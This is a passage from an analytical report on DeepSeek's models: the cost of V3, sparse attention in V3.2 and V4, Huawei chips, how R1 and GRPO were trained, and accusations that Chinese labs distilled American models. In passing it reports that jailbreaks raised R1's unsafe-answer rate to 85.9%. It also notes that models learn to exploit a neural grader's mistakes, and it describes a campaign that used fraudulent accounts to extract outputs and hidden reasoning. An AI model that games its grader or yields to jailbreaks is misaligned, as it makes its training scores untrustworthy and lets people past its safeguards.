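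Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 cost roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, so a model of the same quality should have cost three to four times less by late 2024. Amodei also thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he estimated was worth another factor of two in training cost, so a total saving of about eightfold would have been normal.

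Amodei's argument about the size of the saving is persuasive. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is within the trend. But Amodei ran a competing company and was arguing for export controls, and outsiders can't check either the cost of Sonnet or his twofold adjustment for quality.

The trend of falling costs comes from inventions like MLA and better mixtures of experts, so V3 can be on trend and still contain original work, just as a new processor can be original while keeping up with Moore's law. Amodei's argument undermines the claim that DeepSeek had found a radically cheaper way to build AI, but it has little bearing on whether DeepSeek's methods were its own. He acknowledged that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

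### Sparse attention in V3.2

MLA makes each stored token smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. DeepSeek addressed this in V3.2, whose design first appeared in an experimental version in September 2025.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small additional network, the "lightning indexer", which quickly estimates how relevant each earlier token is:

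score = Σ w × max(0, q · k)

Here q is one of several short queries from the current token, k is a short key from the earlier one, and w is the weight of that query. The main attention then processes only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about a sixtieth of what it would have processed before. The indexer still has to score every token, but this takes little compute because it has few heads and can run in 8-bit arithmetic.

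DeepSeek built the new model from an existing one, V3.1-Terminus, instead of training one from scratch. It first froze the existing model and trained only the indexer for 2.1 billion tokens, until the indexer's scores resembled those of the full attention. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model for another 944 billion tokens so that the model could adapt. Together, the two stages used about 6% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining.

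The experimental version did about as well as V3.1-Terminus on DeepSeek's tests and in a public ranking based on users' preferences. It scored four points higher on one independent test of long documents. This suggests that the model had been spending most of its attention on text it didn't need. But developers can simplify the selection only so far. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested variants of V3.2's indexer and found that several lost no measurable accuracy, but the worst lost about 30 points on a test of long documents.

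DeepSeek's sparse attention has a precedent at OpenAI, which published the Sparse Transformer in 2019 and used a similar method in GPT-3, where some layers attended only to nearby tokens. OpenAI's researchers chose that pattern in advance, whereas V3.2 learns which tokens to attend to for each new one. DeepSeek built its method on top of MLA, using a form in which all heads share the same stored vector, as in Shazeer's multi-query attention.

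### The V4 models

V4 is designed for texts of up to a million tokens and uses two types of attention. The first compresses the stored entries of several neighbouring tokens into one and then, like V3.2, selects the most relevant entries. It also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed. The second compresses much longer stretches but reads all the compressed entries, which gives the model a rough view of the whole text.

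DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation that V3.2 needs to write each token, and 10% of the cache. It estimates that V4-Flash, the smaller model, needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache.

V4-Flash is also the best sign that DeepSeek's training is still becoming more efficient. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. Some of this gain may come from better training data rather than the architecture.

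V4 also changes how information passes from one layer to the next. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. *Hyper-Connections*, a method from ByteDance researchers, keeps several running totals and learns how to mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that the method often made training unstable in deep networks. If each layer's mixing amplified a signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers.

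DeepSeek solved this by requiring that the numbers in the mixing matrix are never negative and that every row and column adds up to 1. Mixing then works like averaging and can't amplify the signal. The software enforces these constraints with an established procedure that rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

V4's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training, also came from outside DeepSeek. The American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues published it as Muon in 2024, and Moonshot AI adapted it for large language models in 2025. So two of V4's main changes from V3 drew on work by other Chinese companies. DeepSeek's early papers had relied much more heavily on work by Google, Meta and Microsoft.

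### Work on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips, as it had DeepSeekMoE, and its dependence on them is harder to end than its dependence on American papers. Other organisations made some of the first progress in reducing this dependence on chips, using V4. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports a claim that the team adjusted all of V4-Pro's parameters using about 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. The claim came from the Shenzhen government, which has an interest in promoting a local company. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper, also covers post-training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware.

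Post-training is easier than pretraining. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2, which it considered large, was a little over 10% of the pretraining cost. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips have done well at running finished models but still struggle with training.

DeepSeek has since assigned its own engineers to the problem. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of several of its software libraries for Huawei's chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the arrangement as an exchange. Huawei has chips but no leading AI lab to prove their worth, and DeepSeek has models but can't buy enough chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

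Pretraining a flagship model on these chips would be a harder test. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), a Chinese newspaper citing several industry sources reported in November 2026 that DeepSeek plans to do this. A plan reported by unnamed sources is weak evidence that the chips are ready. If the plan succeeds, DeepSeek will have replaced a component that it could not reproduce from published papers.

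### Which methods other developers adopted

Other companies, in China and abroad, have copied DeepSeek's designs quite closely. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses MLA and a mixture of experts very similar to V3's, but with more experts. Alibaba's Qwen3 has small experts like those in DeepSeekMoE but no shared ones. Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5. The French company Mistral chose an architecture close to V3's for Mistral Large 3.

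Researchers have also tried to convert existing models to MLA, and *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers on how to do it. In the United States, former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr used the V2 paper's training settings for his own models, according to the introduction to Liang's interview.

It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have adopted DeepSeek's methods, because they no longer publish their architectures in detail. They may instead have found similar or better methods first.

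Liang was not worried about competitors copying DeepSeek's work. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that its researchers took satisfaction in having others follow them. He thought the company's lasting advantage was its team, which would keep learning while competitors caught up. He said that none of the people who developed V2 had returned to China from abroad, and that most were recent graduates or still finishing their doctorates.

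### Liang's fourfold deficit

In the same interview, Liang gave a sober estimate of where China stood. He thought the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because of weaker architectures and training methods. They might also be half as efficient in their use of data, which would double the requirement again:

2 × 2 = 4 times the computing power

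He said this two months after releasing V2, so he evidently didn't think that MLA and DeepSeekMoE had closed the gap. He gave no measurements and had no inside knowledge of OpenAI or Google. He was also explaining why China needed more original research, which gave him a reason to emphasize the gap. But company founders seldom exaggerate how far behind they are, which makes his estimate more believable.

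The estimate is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek had overtaken American labs in efficiency by mid-2024. If Amodei is right that costs fall about fourfold a year, a fourfold deficit equals about one year of progress. V3's low cost five months later does not contradict this, because American labs had also improved and did not publish comparable figures for their newest models.

DeepSeek's lower efficiency doesn't show that it depends on American labs, though, since a lab can invent its own methods and still be behind one that has invented more. In fact, one would expect a gap if American labs kept their best methods secret and DeepSeek had to work out its own. If DeepSeek had been able to copy those methods, it should have been nearly as efficient.

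Liang said that people often described China as a year or two behind, but that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". In his view, Chinese companies had spent 30 years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from the West and then making money from applications. He called V2 quite ordinary by American standards and thought it had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it.

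By his own standard, DeepSeek had begun to contribute by 2024. It developed MLA and the bias method for balancing experts without a competitor demonstrating them first, and its smaller experts and learned sparse attention went well beyond earlier work. Multi-token prediction and 8-bit training were closer to fast following, since American companies had supplied the basic ideas or the hardware.

Few of these techniques came from the safety-motivated labs, although Liang had learned from GPT-3 how much computing power progress would take. The main exception is OpenAI's early sparse attention, though DeepSeek developed a different method. Shazeer co-wrote several of the Google papers that DeepSeek built on, and most of the other earlier work it used came from Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

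## Reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's architecture owed little to OpenAI, but its best-known model, R1, followed OpenAI's o1-preview by four months. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, a model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

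The release of o1 is close to a natural experiment on the demonstration effect, because OpenAI showed the result but kept most of the method secret. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not disclose o1's parameter count or training recipe, and users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

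The experiment isn't perfectly clean, though, because OpenAI had disclosed enough about o1 for competitors to know roughly what to try. It said that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought, meaning written intermediate steps, and that accuracy kept rising with more computation, both in training and while answering.

### The order of events

| Date | Developer | Release | Time from o1-preview |
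|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeekMath, a paper and model that introduced the GRPO algorithm | 7 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 days |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 days |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 days |
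| January 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | About 130 days |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 days |

The bibliography of *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) dates the Kimi k1.5 paper to January 2025 and the finished version of QwQ-32B to March. DeepSeek and Alibaba had released previews of their reasoning models before Google did, and Anthropic came after all three. If DeepSeek and Alibaba took anything from a safety-motivated lab in this case, they therefore took it from OpenAI.

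How quickly China caught up with o1 depends on which version is used for comparison. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. R1 scored 139.7, above o1-preview (135.8) but below the full o1 of December 2024 (142.7). Among the models Epoch AI scored, R1 was the first from outside OpenAI to pass o1-preview. The January version of Google's Flash Thinking model followed a day later with 136.2. No Chinese model passed the full o1 until Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. The popular claim that R1 matched o1 was fair for competition mathematics, where the two were nearly tied, but less so for general ability.

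### How GRPO works

DeepSeek published the algorithm behind R1 before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and showed that it improved a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics.

The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader gives each one a reward. In the simplest case, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

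advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change the probabilities and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself.

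If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success on a hard question has more influence. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups, and attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success.

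GRPO is a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses less computing power. OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and later used it to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. PPO also compares each result with an expectation, but the expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, which is especially hard with a reasoning model because it may correct itself halfway through. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

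*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) compares OpenAI's algorithm, PPO, with DeepSeek's, GRPO, on a model with 16 billion parameters. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on competition mathematics, but after careful tuning it nearly caught up. GRPO therefore saved DeepSeek chips and effort, but a lab with more of both could probably have trained a similar model with PPO.

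### What DeepSeek had before o1

DeepSeekMath was not yet a reasoning model. GRPO raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. Its answers during this training were limited to 1,024 tokens, while R1's precursor, R1-Zero, could eventually write answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

Shao and colleagues also had the model attempt each problem many times, before and after reinforcement learning. After training, its most common answer was right more often, but the share of problems it solved at least once did not rise. They concluded that the training seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce, rather than improve its underlying ability. A team that believed this had little reason to spend heavily on more of the same training.

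Their ideas for improvement included searching a tree of partial solutions and building better models to score individual steps. Neither led to R1, and the January 2025 version of the R1 paper describes both as unsuccessful attempts.

Still, DeepSeek was working on closely related problems. In December 2023, Chinese researchers, including several of the DeepSeekMath team, published Math-Shepherd, a way to score reasoning steps without human labels. It built on OpenAI's work from earlier that year, which used steps labeled by paid workers. According to Shao and colleagues, about 20% of those labels were wrong. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview, DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model that writes formal proofs, with software checking each proof. At least eight of the eleven DeepSeekMath authors later became core contributors to R1.

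By September 2024 DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm, the people and some experience of rewarding a model only for verifiably correct work. It had not shown that using the same approach on a larger model with room for very long answers would make that model much more capable.

### R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues began with the base version of V3, before any post-training. They skipped the usual training on worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. They prompted it only to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers.

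The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. Software compared the final answers to math problems with the known ones and ran code against test cases. The team did not use another neural network to grade the reasoning tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes during long training.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers.

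In the paper's January 2026 revision, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reaches 86.7% if the model answers each problem 16 times and only its most common answer counts. The original January 2025 version gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%. A longer training run may explain the difference, since the revision describes a jump after step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length.

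The model's answers grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering how to reason.

That description needs some qualification. V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning could select and strengthen habits it already had. The team also acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers can't have included much of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it.

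### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and general questions. To make R1, the team first cleaned up thousands of R1-Zero's solutions to make them readable and trained V3's base model on them. They then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 selected answers.

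Making the model's output readable lowered some of its test scores. The first readable version scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and the remaining training stages raised the score to 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero's. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on a test of graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.8%) and a Chinese mathematics contest (78.8% to 88.1%). R1 improved most in the quality of its ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, its score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

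R1-Zero is therefore better evidence of what DeepSeek discovered than R1, which is mainly the version that people could use. The paper attributes R1's vivid first-person style of thinking mostly to DeepSeek's engineering choices and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much.

### What the *Nature* version added

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, with a long supplement that described the training data, compared GRPO with PPO and disclosed that V3's data included text generated by OpenAI's models. It also gave the cost of training R1 from V3's base model for the first time, at about 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek had assumed for V3. That figure excludes V3's own cost and has the same omissions as the V3 figure. R1-Zero accounted for the largest share, with about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, so a company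 that already had the base model, the software and the questions could do that run in just over eight days.

The other main addition was a set of safety tests, one of which used hostile prompts from Anthropic. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% for o1 and 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the testers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and o1's to 12.1%. DeepSeek's separate filtering system cut R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, but people who download the weights don't get that filter.

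### Did DeepSeek discover the method or follow o1?

In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His opinion carries unusual weight because he knew how o1 worked and had little reason to be generous, as OpenAI was about to accuse DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But his remark does not show whether DeepSeek would have looked for those ideas in the autumn of 2024 if o1 had not appeared.

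The timing suggests that o1 affected the search. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all released their first reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. They probably would not have finished so close together if each had been working purely to its own schedule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likens the effect of showing that something is possible to the four-minute mile, and counts the response to o1 as an example.

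On the other hand, 69 days is very little time to build a reasoning model from scratch. DeepSeek needed suitable questions, automatic graders and software for large-scale reinforcement learning, and it already had versions of all three. o1 can explain why DeepSeek's researchers prioritized this work, but not how they finished it so fast.

Moonshot's work supports both points. The Kimi k1.5 paper appeared within days of R1, and its method also used no value model, tree search or step-by-step scoring. Researchers at the two companies may have exchanged ideas, but more likely the simple method was fairly easy to find for a capable team that knew reinforcement learning would work. OpenAI had already done the expensive part, which was finding out that it would.

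Epoch AI adds that some followers used several times less training compute than OpenAI. It estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. This comparison is weak evidence of how little compute DeepSeek needed to reproduce the reasoning, because most of both totals went to pretraining the base models, and DeepSeek had built its less compute-intensive base model for other reasons.

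A well-known Chinese assessment places R1 closer to following. Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist who directs a brain-research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the newspaper *Liberation Daily* that R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". He called it progress "from 1 to 100" at an unprecedented speed, and argued that this kind of progress may matter more. CSET's *Mu-ming Poo* provides a translation of the interview.

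Poo's examples of going from 0 to 1 were the transformer and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters. By that measure o1 was not a breakthrough either, since it combined a transformer with reinforcement learning. Poo works on brain-inspired AI, so he may be inclined to see language models as refinements of an old idea. His phrase still describes R1 well as a product. It fits R1-Zero less well, because nobody had publicly shown that such simple rewards, without human examples, could improve a large model so much.

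DeepSeek learned from o1 that a reasoning model could be built, picked up a few hints about how to train one, and worked out the rest of the method itself. It seems plausible that what it learned from o1 saved it between a few months and a year, though the estimate is a matter of judgement. When o1 came out, DeepSeek had gone seven months since publishing GRPO without announcing a reasoning model, and its researchers doubted that their training added new ability. But they were already moving towards rewards that software could check.

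### When Google would have shown the same thing

Google had published many of the ideas behind reasoning models. In 2022 its researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by including worked steps in the prompt. They also showed that taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy. Google's Minerva, a mathematics model with 540 billion parameters, scored 33.6% on MATH that year. In STaR, another 2022 project, researchers from Stanford and Google repeatedly trained a model on its own correctly answered solutions, a method that was a close precursor to R1-Zero's training.

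DeepMind came closer still in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. It announced that AlphaProof, working with a separate geometry program, had reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning, with proof-checking software providing the reward. However, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A chatbot developer could easily have seen this as a specialised achievement.

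Google released its first reasoning model 98 days after o1-preview, fast enough to suggest that much of the work had already started. Google is unlikely to have released the model any earlier with no competitor to answer, so without OpenAI the first public demonstration of a reasoning model would have come at least three months later. The delay could easily have been longer, since Google had kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public until after ChatGPT. Mid-to-late 2025 is a reasonable guess for when Google would have shown a reasoning model without o1, though it could have been several months earlier or later.

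The stricter baseline also removes DeepMind, so it would exclude AlphaProof but keep Minerva and Google's early chain-of-thought work. Meta would probably have been no quicker, since its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index, below o1-preview.

In either case, DeepSeek might have demonstrated a reasoning model before Google. It had an algorithm that needed little compute, a strong base model by December 2024, and a team that had worked on mathematics for more than a year. If so, without OpenAI, reasoning models would have arrived later everywhere, and a Chinese company would have been the first to demonstrate one.

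### Chinese firsts since R1

Developers had much to gain from being first with reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one.

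A model can be the first to have a particular skill without this showing in its overall score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, may be an example. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train it to divide a task among up to 100 helper agents working in parallel. Anthropic had already described a research system with a lead agent and several helpers in June 2025, so Moonshot's advance was the training and the scale, not showing that the arrangement could work.

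DeepSeek was also ahead of its rivals in openness. R1-Lite-Preview let users read the model's full reasoning a month before Google's first reasoning model did, and R1 was the first reasoning model near the frontier with both downloadable weights and a detailed description of how it was trained. OpenAI could have disclosed as much about o1 but chose not to, so these firsts don't show that DeepSeek was ahead in capability. But DeepSeek's releases gave other developers, including American ones, much more to build on than o1 had given DeepSeek.

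R1-Zero therefore remains the strongest example of a Chinese lab publicly demonstrating something before anyone else. Few, if any, Chinese releases since then, up to October 2026, seem to have changed other developers' beliefs about what was possible as much as o1 did.

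## Training on the outputs of US models

R1-Zero learned from its own attempts at problems, but a developer can also train a model on answers from another company's model. Days after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with the models behind ChatGPT. By September 2026, three US security agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of the same thing.

### What distillation can transfer

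Google researchers described a form of distillation in 2015 in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to all the possible answers. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that could come next. If the teacher gives "river" 60% and "stream" 30%, the student learns both numbers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model don't expose the full probabilities, so a paying customer normally sees only the word the teacher picked. People now mostly use "distillation" to mean training on text that a stronger model wrote.

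*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four uses for the stronger model. The model can write examples, spell out its reasoning, clean up existing data, or grade the student model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Distillation passes on only the skills the developer thought to ask the teacher model about, and it stops when the developer loses access to that model. By contrast, someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model and could run it indefinitely, and a published idea also stays available. Distillation also can't begin before the teacher exists, so nobody outside OpenAI could have distilled a reasoning model before September 2024.

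Anthropic calls distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, widely used and legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). American labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about permission to distil another company's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

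### What the accusers claim

DeepSeek did not respond to questions about OpenAI's first accusation, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News International.

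Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column of the table estimates the total tokens for each company, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges claimed | Main skills targeted | Implied tokens |
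|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek is the best-known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert thinks its use of Claude was probably the work of a small team and would have had a negligible effect on its next model. CNAS overstates the scale when it argues that, even divided among three companies, the total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. An equal third would be roughly 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS gives for R1, and DeepSeek's actual share is less than 6.4 billion.

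Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a specific company with high confidence, using account records and information shared by other companies. Outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the finding. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argued that China's apparent progress didn't mean the controls had failed, since much of that progress came from American models.

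In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September, in the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.ai), and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

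The advisory puts the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. Taken literally, that is around a thousand tokens per exchange, so Lambert's assumption may be much too high, but the phrase is too vague to confirm this.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it excluded the cost of data obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). DeepSeek had never claimed that the figure covered its earlier work on data, so the objection doesn't show that the calculation was wrong.

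On 30 September OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. It had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to a Russian news report, *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026).

### The replies and the independent evidence

None of the six companies immediately answered questions about the September advisory (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry.

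China's Commerce Ministry had earlier rejected the charge that Moonshot distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The ministry also argued that distillation was widespread in both China and the United States, as CSET notes in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second argument is true, but it is in tension with the denial.

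DeepSeek has admitted that V3's web data included answers generated by OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, since any developer collecting text from the web by 2024 would have picked up some ChatGPT output.

Better evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them.

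These papers show that the practice was open and fairly normal among Chinese researchers, but not how much it contributed to the companies' flagship models.

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions found that the output of the Chinese model Kimi K3 closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT models on some prompts, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. They said this could not establish distillation. A DeepSeek model did not show the same resemblance to Claude.

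The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reported in July that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to build K3. It is well established that some Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, but the figures for how much each company used come almost entirely from its accusers.

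### How much it is worth

DeepSeek has supplied some of the best public data on what distillation can do. It used R1 to write training examples for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI compares the results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on two mathematics tests.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
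| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The training set had about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule, one pass through it with the 32-billion-parameter model takes:

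6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/4,300 of the compute used to pretrain V3, R1's base model. But the comparison understates the compute that distillation depends on, because it leaves out what Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen and what DeepSeek used to build R1.

Epoch AI estimates that matching a distilled model's score without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. The large gap between these estimates suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Broader comparisons point to smaller reductions in compute. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its method.

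OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, also give some indication of how much compute distillation saves. They probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several. It doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold, which is roughly the gap in computing resources between the leading American labs and the poorer Chinese ones.

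The guess has several caveats. As the table shows, small students lose much of the teacher's ability. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. And the leading labs could keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

The remaining caveat, from Lambert, is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Claude's answers can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts takes most of the computing power. An American model can still supply problems or grade the results, but the Chinese company has to run the training itself.

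Lambert thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3 used only about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. But he warns that training on a good model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. He doubts that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities.

CNAS takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if their campaigns were not worthwhile. This is a good reason to think the benefit exceeded the cost, but the benefit may still have been modest, because buying answers is much cheaper than buying a large cluster of chips.

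CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the benefit of distillation directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in fields such as coding. This may be because those fields are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies have put more effort into them since they are useful.

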